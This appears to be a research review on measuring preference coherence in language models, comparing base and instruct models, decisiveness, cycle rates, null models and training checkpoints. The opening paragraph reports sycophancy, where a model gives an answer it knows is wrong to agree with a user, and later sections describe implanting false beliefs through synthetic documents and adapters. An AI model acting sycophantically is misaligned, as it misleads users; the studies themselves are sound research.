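Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied cases where a model knows the right answer to a science question but gives a wrong one after the user states a wrong opinion. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version to find out whether post-training creates this behaviour. Their main experiments stated the opinion in the first person. The base model has not had the post-training that makes "I" the user and "you" the model, so for this comparison they replaced the opinion with a bare statement that the answer is, say, B. They used the same wording for the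 instruct model but kept its chat template, so the comparison controls for phrasing but not for the template.

Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They copied a head's output from a run with one answer into a run with a different answer, and measured how far this restored the first answer. The heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effects in the base and instruct models, with a correlation of 0.96. The heads that carry the stated opinion were also present in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the instruct model.

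The result about answer retrieval is encouraging for a coherence study. Chen and colleagues identified the attention heads involved by swapping the letters attached to two answers, so these heads help the model track an answer when its letter changes. Llama-3.1-8B can evidently do this before post-training, at least on some questions. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the same base model picked the first option on nearly every survey question.

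Differences between the two studies could explain this. Chen and colleagues used factual questions and kept only those that both models answered correctly, including after the swaps. Their prompt also ended with the words "The answer is" and an open bracket, which made a letter the natural next token. Liu and colleagues asked about opinions and used a different prompt. A base model may be able to follow a format for one kind of question and prompt but not another, so researchers should test it on the ones they intend to use.

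Fully matching the prompts would also require running the instruct model on the base model's plain prompt. If the instruct model's coherence fell to the base model's level, the prompt would explain most of the gap. If its coherence stayed high, the chat template could not explain the gap. Neither result would rule out the main possible explanation, which is that the instruct model is better at following the format because post-training changed its weights and not just its usual prompt.

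### Training every model on the format

The most thorough fix is to teach all the models the answer format before testing them. Liu and colleagues show how to do this with opinion questions. For political party, they took 100 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and reworded each one 25 times. In the balanced version of the data, half of the 2,500 examples have the Democratic answer and half have the Republican one, so every example teaches the format while the opinions roughly cancel out.

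Supervised fine-tuning on balanced data mostly worked. An agreement score of 0.5 means that a model matches both groups equally often. After fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.64 across the three models and six question sets, and from 0.41 to 0.54 on the party questions.

The training may have removed a leaning that the base model had, so a score near 0.5 does not show that it had none. Liu and colleagues tested this with their eleven versions of Llama, whose political leanings ran from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning, on data with between 40 and 60% Democratic answers, could bring every version back to 0.5. Balanced training on the same subject as the test could therefore erase the preferences that a coherence study is meant to measure.

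Preference optimisation erased less of the models' existing preferences. With balanced data, it left the models close to where they started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When preference optimisation and reinforcement learning were used in sequence, some models did not reach 0.5 with any data mixture. But before using these methods, Liu and colleagues had to teach the models the format with supervised fine-tuning.

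The balanced data also made the models less decisive. Liu and colleagues measure confidence as

C = 1 − H / log k

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the k options, a measure of how evenly they are spread. C is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was nearly 1 when all the answers came from one group, and below 0.25 when the data were balanced. With two options, 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. The likely reason is that the model saw conflicting answers to the same questions.

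Adding other training stages on balanced data raised confidence to between about 0.5 and more than 0.9, but agreement mostly stayed near 0.5. The training method, as well as the model, therefore affects how decisive a format-trained control looks.

Small imbalances in the fine-tuning data are also risky, because supervised fine-tuning made the models' answers more one-sided than the data on the questions it covered. The difference averaged 13 to 17 percentage points across the unbalanced mixtures. The effect mostly disappeared on other questions and was much weaker when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

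Models with equal scores can have different training histories. Liu and colleagues told some models to ignore the question and give the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after both stages switched on 58% of the questions where they had given the answer of the group they leaned towards. Those that had first learned Republican answers and then returned to neutral switched on 7%. A base model and an instruct model that look equally neutral after format training may therefore still respond differently to a change of prompt.

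### Format data that carry preferences

Liu and colleagues found that teaching the format can transfer an assistant's preferences if the assistant supplies the answers, even when the tasks are ordinary ones. They took pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from one of three sets: sentences with an ambiguous reference, exam questions, or school maths problems. None of the questions asked for an opinion. They then trained smaller base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers.

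The two teachers' students ended up with leanings that differed in the same direction as their teachers' did. This held on average for every student model, every set of tasks and every way of dividing the public. It held even for the maths problems, which have free-text answers instead of numbered options, so the students were not just copying a habit of choosing certain numbers. The effect varied in size and was weakest in the Qwen student.

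A coherence study that uses an assistant's answers to teach its controls the question format could therefore also teach them some of the assistant's preferences. The controls might then look coherent because of the effect the study set out to test.

A program could generate safer training data, such as questions about which option contains an animal's name or the larger number, with the right answer placed equally often under each letter. Because these questions have definite answers, the data would not contain contradictions, and it would teach the model little about which outcomes are good.

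Researchers would give the same training to every model, including the instruct model, whose utilities they could measure before and after. If its utilities changed a lot, the training would not be neutral. If they stayed the same and the base model became as coherent as the instruct model, difficulty with the format would explain most of the original gap in coherence. As of December 2026, no published study of preference coherence appears to have done this.

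### Whether to test base models at all

Chan and colleagues go further and recommend that research on reasoning focus on instruct models. A base model is trained to produce likely text, which includes mistakes. When it gives a wrong answer, researchers cannot tell whether it failed to reason or was not trying to answer. Post-training does not guarantee that a model is trying, but it gives researchers much better reason to think it is. They also argue that findings about base models may not apply to instruct models.

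The first part of this argument also applies to preferences. A low coherence score is as ambiguous as a wrong answer, so it cannot by itself show that pretraining produced no preference ranking. The recommendation to test only instruct models is harder to adopt, because such a study cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. However, Chan and colleagues allow methods that make base models follow instructions, provided that researchers show the methods work.

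A high score needs different treatment. Chan and colleagues don't count a base model's valid conclusions as evidence of reasoning, because they regard them as by-products of predicting text. In preference studies, one of the hypotheses under test is that a model's ranking comes from predicting text. If a base model ranks a cure above an epidemic because people write that way, the comparison has succeeded. The result would be misleading only if the ranking came from something like word repetition or length.

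### Checks before scoring

The portfolio study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, includes a useful test for position bias. It offers a model the same portfolio as both Option A and Option B, and computes

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

R is 1 if the model gives the two letters equal probability and 0 if it always picks one of them. A bias of 4 in log-odds gives an R of 0.04. The table shows the results for six of the study's models with public weights, all of them post-trained.

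| Model | Probability on valid letters | Equal treatment of identical options (R) | Transitivity after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 |

Gemma 4 31B always gives a valid letter, but it puts nearly all its probability on one of two identical options. After the log-odds correction, its choices are still transitive in 96.8% of the triples tested. Like every other model in the study, it also preferred the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk. A model that fails the test of identical options can therefore still have a ranking, but researchers should not average its probabilities. These portfolios differ only in two numbers,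 so the correction may work less well for outcomes described in words.

Chen and colleagues use a stricter test of whether the letters a model chooses refer to the options. In each four-option question, they swap the letters of the right answer and a wrong one but not the texts, then swap the texts but not the letters. They repeat this for all three wrong answers and keep the question only if the model prefers the right answer's letter every time, so a model that has memorised a letter or favours a position fails.

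A comparison model should pass the following checks before a researcher reads its choices as preferences:

1. "A" and "B" together receive most of the probability.
2. The model treats identical options equally, or has a bias that the log-odds correction removes.
3. Its choice follows an option when the letters or the texts change places.
4. It gets a known ranking right, such as city populations, in the same format.
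5. Its choice reverses when the question asks which outcome is worse.

The researcher should run the same tests on the instruct model and set the pass marks before looking at any preferences. The tests should also use different questions from those used to measure preferences. Chen and colleagues can discard questions that a model gets wrong because they are studying what happens to its correct answers. If a coherence study discarded the pairs on which a base model answered inconsistently, it would inflate the coherence it measured.

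If a control model can't follow the question format, the researcher can try another prompt or train the model on the format. If the model still fails, the study should report how it failed and leave its coherence score blank, as Liu and colleagues did with their base models' opinions.

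## Decisive answers that look like coherent preferences

A base model can pass all of these format checks and still answer less firmly than the assistant built from it. That difference alone can produce a large gap in measured coherence, even if both models rank the outcomes in the same order.

### One ranking, different firmness

Suppose a model gives a pet parrot a utility of 0, a horse 1 and a kayak 2, and picks x over y with probability

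p(x,y) = σ( k · [u(x) − u(y)] )

As before, σ turns log-odds into a probability. The multiplier k scales all the utilities by the same factor, so it changes how decisively the model chooses but not how it ranks the options.

With k = 0.5, the model picks the kayak over the horse 62.2% of the time, the horse over the parrot 62.2% of the time, and the kayak over the parrot 73.1% of the time. If it answers once per pair, the chance of a cycle is

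0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269 + 0.378 × 0.378 × 0.731 = 0.208

With k = 3, the three probabilities rise to 95.26%, 95.26% and 99.753%, and the chance of a cycle is

0.9526 × 0.9526 × 0.00247 + 0.0474 × 0.0474 × 0.99753 = 0.0045

The cycle rate falls from about 21%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, to 0.45%. That is below the 1% that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models, yet the order of the three outcomes is the same.

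A long list contains many closer pairs than this example. Suppose that its utilities follow a bell curve and that every outcome has the same amount of noise. The average confidence C then determines the expected cycle rate:

r = sin( π (C − ½) )

cycle rate = ¼ − (3 / 2π) · arcsin( r² / 2 )

This gives a cycle rate of 22.7% when average confidence is 60%, 9.1% at 80%, 2.6% at 90% and 0.7% at 95%. For GPT-4o, whose average confidence is 90.3%, it gives 2.4%. The rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o is about 2.5% if their logarithm is base 10.

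The closeness of the match is probably partly luck, because real utilities need not follow a bell curve. It still suggests that GPT-4o's cycle rate is roughly what one noisy ranking would produce at that level of decisiveness. That rate is evidence of a real order, since equally firm choices in random directions would give 25%. But rising decisiveness alone could explain why cycle rates fall among more capable models, even if their preferences are no better ordered.

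### Why post-training sharpens answers

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies, so if 70% of writers would pick a horse over a kayak, the best prediction is 70%. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for high-scoring answers. If "A" scores 0.6 and "B" scores 0.5, answering "A" with probability p gives an average score of 0.5 + 0.1p, which is highest when p is 1. A slight advantage can therefore push the model towards certainty. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it.

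The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which compared the base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU exam questions. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Given the same plain prompt, the instruct models were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their calibration error was 13.1 points higher. Adding the chat template raised the error by another 2.7 points. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from the weights, and giving both models the same prompt would not remove it.

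*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found a similar change in a pair of older models, Pythia and Dolly. Developers made Dolly by training Pythia on instructions. The paper measures entropy, which is 1.39 when a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers and 0 when it is certain of one. Entropy was 1.32 for the seven-billion-parameter Pythia and 0.92 for the matching Dolly, while calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Base models can also be confident, though. One listed as the base version of Qwen-7B was more than 95% confident but got only 32.8% of the questions right.

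Base models are usually better calibrated than post-trained ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that when base models answered directly, their confidence closely matched their accuracy, even at a billion parameters or fewer, but post-training could break this match. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, more confident in its responses, while the difference in confidence between right and wrong ones shrank.

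Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. In a choice between two options, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature of one-third is the same as k = 3. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, reduces entropy and makes a model worse at predicting real text, with a larger effect in larger models. If the same holds for choices between outcomes, some of the trend towards coherence in large assistants may come from stronger sharpening.

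A model can answer an opinion question almost identically each time it is asked. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer survey questions as different people, 50 times for each of 100 combinations of question and person. The answer never varied for 57 of those combinations. When the target distribution was 70% fives and 30% fours, the model answered "5" in all 200 calls. Unanimous answers therefore don't necessarily mean that the model represents the matter as one-sided.

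### Which measures change

The table uses the parrot, the horse and the kayak again. The last two columns are based on the majority of 20 answers for each pair, with ties split evenly. The last column shows how often the true ranking would predict that majority.

| Multiplier k | Average confidence | Cycle rate, one answer per pair | Cycle rate, majority of 20 | Best possible held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
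| 0.5 | 66% | 20.8% | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 12.7% | 0.02% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.45% | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |

Decisiveness changes directly, because it measures firmness and nothing else. The cycle rate changes almost as much when researchers calculate it from choice probabilities. Three options form a cycle unless one of them beats both of the others. Adding this up over all the triples in a long list gives approximately

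cycle rate = ¼ − 3V

where V is the variance of the options' average win rates. If every choice is a coin flip, all the win rates are 0.5, V is 0 and the cycle rate is 25%. If a model follows one ranking with complete certainty, the win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and the cycle rate is 0. Between these extremes, firmer answers and a more consistent order both increase V, and the cycle rate cannot distinguish them.

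Held-out accuracy changes because the answers used to check the predictions are noisy. With k = 0.5, even predictions made from the exact ranking would match only 90% of the majorities. If researchers checked the predictions against single answers, the limit would be 66%, the same as the average confidence. A base model with a perfectly consistent ranking could therefore fail an 85% entry requirement that its assistant passes easily.

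The correlation between repeated fits should change least. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's utilities barely changed with temperature but were more sensitive to the number of answers per question. A base model that chooses close to 50–50 between options would need many more answers per question before two fits agreed, unless researchers read its probabilities directly.

### Comparing models at equal decisiveness

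One remedy is to give both models the same decisiveness before calculating anything else. A researcher multiplies every log-odds value from one model by a constant m:

log-odds′ = m · log-odds

The researcher then adjusts m until the two models have the same average confidence. In the example, m = 1/6 turns the model with k = 3 into the one with k = 0.5, and the difference in cycle rate disappears. If an instruct model still has fewer cycles than its base model after this adjustment, its choices fit a single ranking better than the base model's do. No published comparison of preference coherence between a base model and its instruct version appears to include this adjustment.

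Softening the instruct model is safer than sharpening the base model, because a very large m turns every slight lean toward one option into a full choice and can make even an untrained network appear perfectly coherent. The adjustment requires probabilities rather than sampled answers, and researchers should remove position bias before applying it.

A single multiplier is right only if post-training sharpened all choices equally. If it sharpened choices about human lives much more than choices about kayaks, the relative utilities have changed, and the softened model will still differ from its base version. That difference should count as a change in preferences.

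Another remedy is to check whether two choices predict a third. Under the logistic rule, the log-odds of x over z equal the log-odds of x over y plus those of y over z. In the example, the sums are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the softer model and 3 + 3 = 6 for the firmer one, so both pass. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this relationship to measure how far a model's judgments of other models' answers depart from a single scale. A model that splits every pair 50–50 would also pass, so a study also has to report how decisive the model is.

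### Nulls fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers can also compare a model with a simulated chooser that has one ranking and a similar amount of noise. This simulation is called a null. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a positive strength s(i) and predicts

P(i ≻ j) = s(i) / ( s(i) + s(j) )

The Bradley–Terry model is the logistic rule again, with the logarithm of the strength as the utility. Like the Thurstonian model, it always implies one consistent order, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, so any cycles in data simulated from it come from noise.

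*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) used such a null in a study of film preferences. The study tested a smaller and a larger assistant from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Plus, and Mistral Small 3.2 and Large 3. Given only titles and years, the models chose between two films at a time from a set of 200. Each made 20,000 comparisons at temperature 0, in five runs of 4,000. All eight favoured critically acclaimed films with modest audiences over commercial hits without critical acclaim.

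For each model, Jee and Shaw counted cycles among the triples of films for which the model had compared all three pairs. They then simulated the same comparisons twice, once with fair coin flips and once with the model's fitted Bradley–Terry strengths.

| Source of the choices | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25.0% |
| Bradley–Terry null, across the eight models | 16.1–19.9% |
| Actual choices, across the eight models | 3.8–12.7% |

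Every model produced fewer cycles than its own null, so Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The fitted strengths predicted 68.9 to 83.0% of choices on held-out pairs, or 82 to 90% of the highest accuracy that each model's consistency allowed. Measuring accuracy relative to this limit reduces the penalty for noisy answers.

Some of the models' apparent extra coherence over their nulls may come from the temperature setting. When Jee and Shaw repeated questions ten times at temperature 0, at least 95.9% of answers matched the majority answer, and three models never varied. In the null, however, each comparison is a fresh random draw.

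The gap between the null and the data also depends on which pairs are compared. If researchers asked about every pair once and fitted the strengths by maximum likelihood, the fit would reproduce each film's number of wins, and for a long list those numbers almost completely determine the cycle rate. The null would then match the data to within half a percentage point, whatever choices the model made. Jee and Shaw could find a larger gap because their procedure concentrated on films of similar strength. The Bradley–Terry model predicts nearly even odds for such pairs, but the assistants answered them firmly. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also describes earlier research that found cycles are most common among similar items.

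*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reaches the opposite result with a more flexible null. It calculates each item's average win rate, then fits a curve that predicts each choice from the difference between the two items' win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% for equal items. The researchers simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real one, and compare how often the real and simulated answers violate strong stochastic transitivity. The seven assistants had more violations than the simulated data, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one option order at a time.

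The number of answers per pair may explain much of the disagreement. The film study has about one answer for each possible pair, so many reversals would occur by chance under its null. The other study asked about every pair at least eight times. Repetition reduces the noise in the null, which makes an unusual but stable choice between two items easier to detect. A comparison of base and instruct models should therefore use the same pairs and the same number of answers per pair for both. It should also use a statistic that the fit does not already determine, such as how well two choices predict a third.

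The film data also show that a model can give firm answers without having an equally stable ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that never varied on repeated questions, but its rankings from separate runs had the lowest average correlation of any model, 0.83. GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest, 0.93. The runs did not all use the same pairs, so a model can give the same answer every time a question is repeated while its answers to different questions support somewhat different rankings.

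### Whether decisiveness is part of having preferences

Some researchers would object to separating firmness from coherence. A complete ranking places one option above the other in every pair, and a model that picks a cure over an epidemic only 52% of the time hardly seems to prefer the cure. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret rising decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* goes further and uses decisiveness as its measure of preference coherence. It argues that particular preferences stop being meaningful as they approach chance. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, applies the same measure to model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. It found that decisiveness tends to rise with capability and that almost every model organism scored well below the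 model it came from. One commenter thought the measure might be tracking something real but found the other evidence of damage weak.

A model's decisiveness can fall whether or not its ranking of outcomes changes. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, training Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an invented behaviour reduced its decisiveness score from 65.3 to 33.4 out of 100. Under the bell-curve assumption, answers closer to 50/50 would be enough to explain this drop, and would raise the cycle rate from about 7% to 19%, even if the ranking stayed the same. A scrambled ranking could also lower the score. Correlating the utilities from before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

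A complete ranking may include ties, which weakens the appeal to completeness. A model that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete and transitive preferences, although they are useless for predicting its choices. Completeness does rule out having no attitude towards a pair, but a 50–50 split cannot show whether a model is indifferent or has no attitude.

The objection is stronger when the question is how a model will behave, because a model that picks the better outcome 99% of the time will bring about the worse one far less often than a model that picks it 52% of the time. Answering more decisively may also turn a forecast into something more like a preference. When a base model picks an answer 70% of the time, that can reflect disagreement among the people it is predicting, while an assistant that always gives the majority answer favors one side of that disagreement.

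But a user can make the same change by lowering the temperature, and few people would say that this gives a model values. So although decisiveness belongs in a description of a model's preferences, greater decisiveness is poor evidence that post-training created them. The city-population control could help here too, by showing whether post-training multiplies the log-odds by a larger factor for outcomes than for populations, after allowing for any gain in knowledge.

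## Checkpoints from pretraining and post-training

A comparison between a base model and its instruct version treats all of post-training as one step. Researchers can divide it up by measuring coherence in every checkpoint, or saved copy, of one model. The point where the score rises narrows down which training could have caused the increase.

### The available series

Some series of checkpoints come from pretraining. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the last checkpoint has been trained on about 300 billion. The Allen Institute for AI has released pretraining checkpoints for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which are much stronger models than Pythia. However, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*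 that the OLMo 3 series lacks the earliest phase of training.

Other series have a release for each stage of post-training. The OLMo models and Tulu 3, which the same institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1, come as a base model and as versions released after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows what a rise in coherence at each point would suggest.

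| Where coherence rises | What the model is learning to do | What this would suggest | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early or middle pretraining | Predict general text | A ranking learned from human writing | The model has begun to understand the question |
| Late pretraining | Predict selected text, often including worked answers | A ranking learned from that text | Format-following, or a lower learning rate |
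| SFT | Imitate example answers | One consistent character | Format-following |
| DPO | Favour the better of two answers | Values of whoever judged the answers | Firmer answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Produce answers that score highly | Values in the scoring procedure | Firmer answers |

The data used in a training stage limits what a model can learn from it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' paper, reports that reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used maths problems and prompts with constraints on the answer. If coherence rose at that stage, values in that data would be an unlikely cause.

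For DPO, firmer answers are a serious alternative because of how the method works. Given a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the SFT checkpoint it started from. The expression in square brackets is the change in the log-odds between the two answers since training began. At the start it is zero, so the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss is still 0.31 after the odds have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. So if the judges always prefer the same answer, minimizing the loss keeps pushing the model towards certainty.

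### Decisiveness after different kinds of post-training

The study closest to a direct test is *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which uses the fitted decisiveness score described earlier. It is mainly about how to give a model a new belief or habit without damaging it. The usual method is to train the post-trained model on synthetic documents, but this makes the model's choices less decisive, as it did for Qwen3-14B. The study proposes grafting instead. The researchers train the base model on the documents, store the change as an adapter (a small set of additions to the weights), and add the adapter to the post-trained model.

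The researchers tested grafting on OLMo 3 32B, whose Instruct and Think post-training branches start from the same checkpoint. Instruct produces an ordinary assistant, while Think produces a model that writes out its reasoning first. The synthetic documents described an assistant that cares strongly about animal welfare. They trained one adapter before post-training and others at later checkpoints, then measured decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

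| Model tested | No adapter | Adapter trained before post-training | Adapters trained during or after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Instruct | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Final Think | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0–21.6 |

The scores without an adapter are the most relevant to where coherence comes from. Two models with the same pretraining differ by 28 points, so pretraining alone doesn't determine how decisive an assistant looks. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for GPT-4o, a gap this large would correspond to cycle rates of about 9% and 19%, even if both models had the same ranking.

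The answer format could explain some of the gap. The researchers read preferences from next-token probabilities, and a model trained to reason first may not be ready to answer at that point. On a separate test of whether people, companies and objects are real, the Think model gave real ones an average probability of 77%, compared with 94% for the Instruct model. The researchers suspect that OLMo's chat format and thinking tokens are responsible, and for that test they compare only versions of the same checkpoint. The same caution seems sensible when comparing decisiveness across checkpoints.

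The experiment also doesn't show when decisiveness first appears. The researchers tested checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and during or after reinforcement learning, but not the checkpoint where the two branches begin. They plot the scores of the unmodified SFT and DPO checkpoints without giving the numbers.

The study also compares two versions of Qwen3-14B. The official post-trained model scores 65.3. For a controlled experiment, the researchers made the other version by pretraining the base model a little more on educational web pages, then post-training it with only SFT on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. This version scores 17.6. Training on ordinary example conversations evidently doesn't guarantee decisive preferences.

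That model may also have struggled with question formats. It scored 74.9% on MMLU, so it had kept its general knowledge. But it scored only 19.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%.

SFT can also leave a model quite decisive. A version of the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron Super scored about 62 after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. Nemotron Super is much larger than Qwen3-14B and had different pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. Still, its score is evidence against the idea that only DPO or reinforcement learning can produce a high score.

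The Nemotron results also show how order effects affect the measurement. Before the Thurstonian fit, the same model's decisiveness was 98.2, but its order consistency was only 69.8%, which suggests that swapping the options often changed its choice. The study randomises option order but does not correct for order effects, so a position bias acts like noise and lowers the fitted score. If a later training stage reduced this bias, decisiveness would rise even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

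### What the adapters add

The researchers suggest that training on synthetic documents disrupts the post-training that gave a model its coherence. This would explain why only the adapter trained before post-training leaves decisiveness intact. If they are right, an assistant's decisiveness depends on weight changes from post-training that later training can easily disturb.

A simpler explanation is that the grafted adapter changes the model less and so might also damage it less. The researchers asked the final Instruct model about an invented company and its AI system. The model's answers were judged to treat both as real 0% of the time with the grafted adapter and 90% of the time with an adapter trained on the Instruct model itself.

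Another experiment answers this objection for Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained the model on false claims, such as the claim that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. They then compared the grafted version with an earlier checkpoint of the directly trained version, chosen because it held the false beliefs about as strongly as the grafted one.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Decisiveness | GPQA Diamond |
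|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8% | 65.3 | 62.1% |
| Grafted | 81.8% | 60.1 | 57.9% |
| Directly trained | 84.2% | 33.1 | 37.0% |

Even at similar levels of belief, direct training reduced decisiveness far more. But it also lowered the science score by 25 points, so decisiveness may have fallen because the training damaged a general ability to answer questions. The adapters therefore show that training after post-training can weaken measured preferences, but not that post-training created the ranking of outcomes.

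### When a hidden state begins to affect choice

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, follow a different aspect of preference through post-training. They change a model's internal activity in a way associated with valence (how good or bad a state is) and test whether this affects a later choice.

The steering vector comes from short first-person passages about four positive states, such as relief and contentment, and four negative ones, such as dread and frustration. It is the difference between the model's average middle-layer activity on the positive and negative passages, after removing directions that also vary a lot in neutral text. Steering means adding this vector to the model's activity, at a dose from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive).

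Each session then goes as follows:

1. The model visits two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about its experience on each visit.
2. Berg and Kaiser steer the model during its visits to one zone but not the other.
3. They switch the steering off and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.

The choice is measured as a margin, the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. Steering can affect this margin in two ways. Positive steering makes the descriptions more pleasant, and the model can read them when choosing a zone. It also changes the cache, which stores the results of earlier calculations for each token so that the model doesn't have to repeat them.

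Berg and Kaiser separate the two effects by feeding the finished transcript to the model again without steering. The new margin shows the effect of the words alone. Because the text is identical in both runs, the original margin minus the new one shows the effect of the hidden state.

In one published session, which used text written without steering, the margin in favor of the steered zone was 1.78 with an ordinary cache and 3.53 with a cache from positive steering at full dose. If the model had to pick one of the two zones, it would pick the steered one with probabilities of 86% and 97%, respectively. Berg and Kaiser found robust hidden-state effects in five of seven post-trained models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

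They then tested four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, with 80 sessions each, and estimated how steeply the margin rises with the dose. They plot and describe the slopes but don't give numbers. The effects of the words and of the hidden state are both small in the base model and somewhat larger after SFT. Most of the increase happens during DPO, and reinforcement learning slightly reduces the effects.

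The valence direction hardly changes across checkpoints. Berg and Kaiser measured it separately at each one and compared the directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. The base model's direction has a similarity of 0.995 with the final model's, and the SFT and DPO directions have a similarity of 0.9998. They conclude that the model already represents valence after pretraining, and that DPO teaches it to choose accordingly.

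This is the clearest case so far of a preference-like behaviour that appears at a particular stage of training. However, the model makes only one choice between two zones, so the experiment doesn't test whether its choices form a ranking and can't measure coherence. The result also comes from a single family of checkpoints.

Another experiment by Berg and Kaiser makes it less clear that DPO gives the model a stake in its own states. They rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In OLMo-2-32B, steering during Maya's visits affected the model's own choice 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits. They also asked the model which zone Sam, who had visited neither, would choose. Steering shifted this prediction at least as much as it shifted the model's choice for itself. Steering seems mainly to make a zone look better or worse for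 anyone, which is also what we would expect from a model that predicts what people would choose.

### Transcripts and directions from the final model

Berg and Kaiser used the final Instruct model to write all the transcripts for the checkpoint comparison, so the earlier checkpoints read text in another model's style, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base model had no post-training on such conversations. Its weak response could mean that it has no preference about the hidden state, or that it wasn't treating the last line as a question to answer.

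The effect of the zone descriptions on a model's choices is a positive control that helps distinguish a model that lacks the preference from one that isn't answering as the visitor. With strong negative steering, the descriptions of one zone are full of dread, while those of the other are lively and pleasant. A model answering as the visitor should avoid the frightening zone. The base model's choices depend little even on these visible descriptions, so its indifference to the hidden state is weak evidence that it lacks the preference.

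The increase at DPO is harder to dismiss, since the SFT checkpoint has already learned to answer questions. But more confident answers alone would steepen both slopes, because the slopes are in log-odds. If DPO multiplied all log-odds by three, both slopes would triple and their ratio would stay the same. If the effect of the hidden state grew by a larger factor than the other effect, that would suggest DPO had changed how the model uses that state.

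In the main analysis, the steering vector also came from the Instruct model. A vector from the final checkpoint could fit earlier checkpoints poorly and make them look unresponsive. Berg and Kaiser checked this by giving each checkpoint its own vector. The results were essentially the same, as expected given that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, but this check doesn't address the transcripts.

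In one version of the experiment, which they ran on the seven post-trained models, they removed the descriptions and left only a statement that the model was in a given zone, followed by an empty reply. The hidden state still affected choices as expected in every model, though in Gemma-3-27B random directions also had large effects. Running this version on the four OLMo checkpoints would remove the final model's writing from the comparison. Researchers could also have each checkpoint write transcripts and show all of them to every checkpoint, which would separate the effect of the writer from that of the reader.

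The same problem can arise in a coherence study. If researchers use the final model to choose the outcomes, select the pairs or train a probe, the test may favor that model. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm, for example, selects pairs of outcomes that the model under test ranks close together. Pairs selected for one checkpoint might be easy for another, so all checkpoints should also answer the same randomly chosen pairs.

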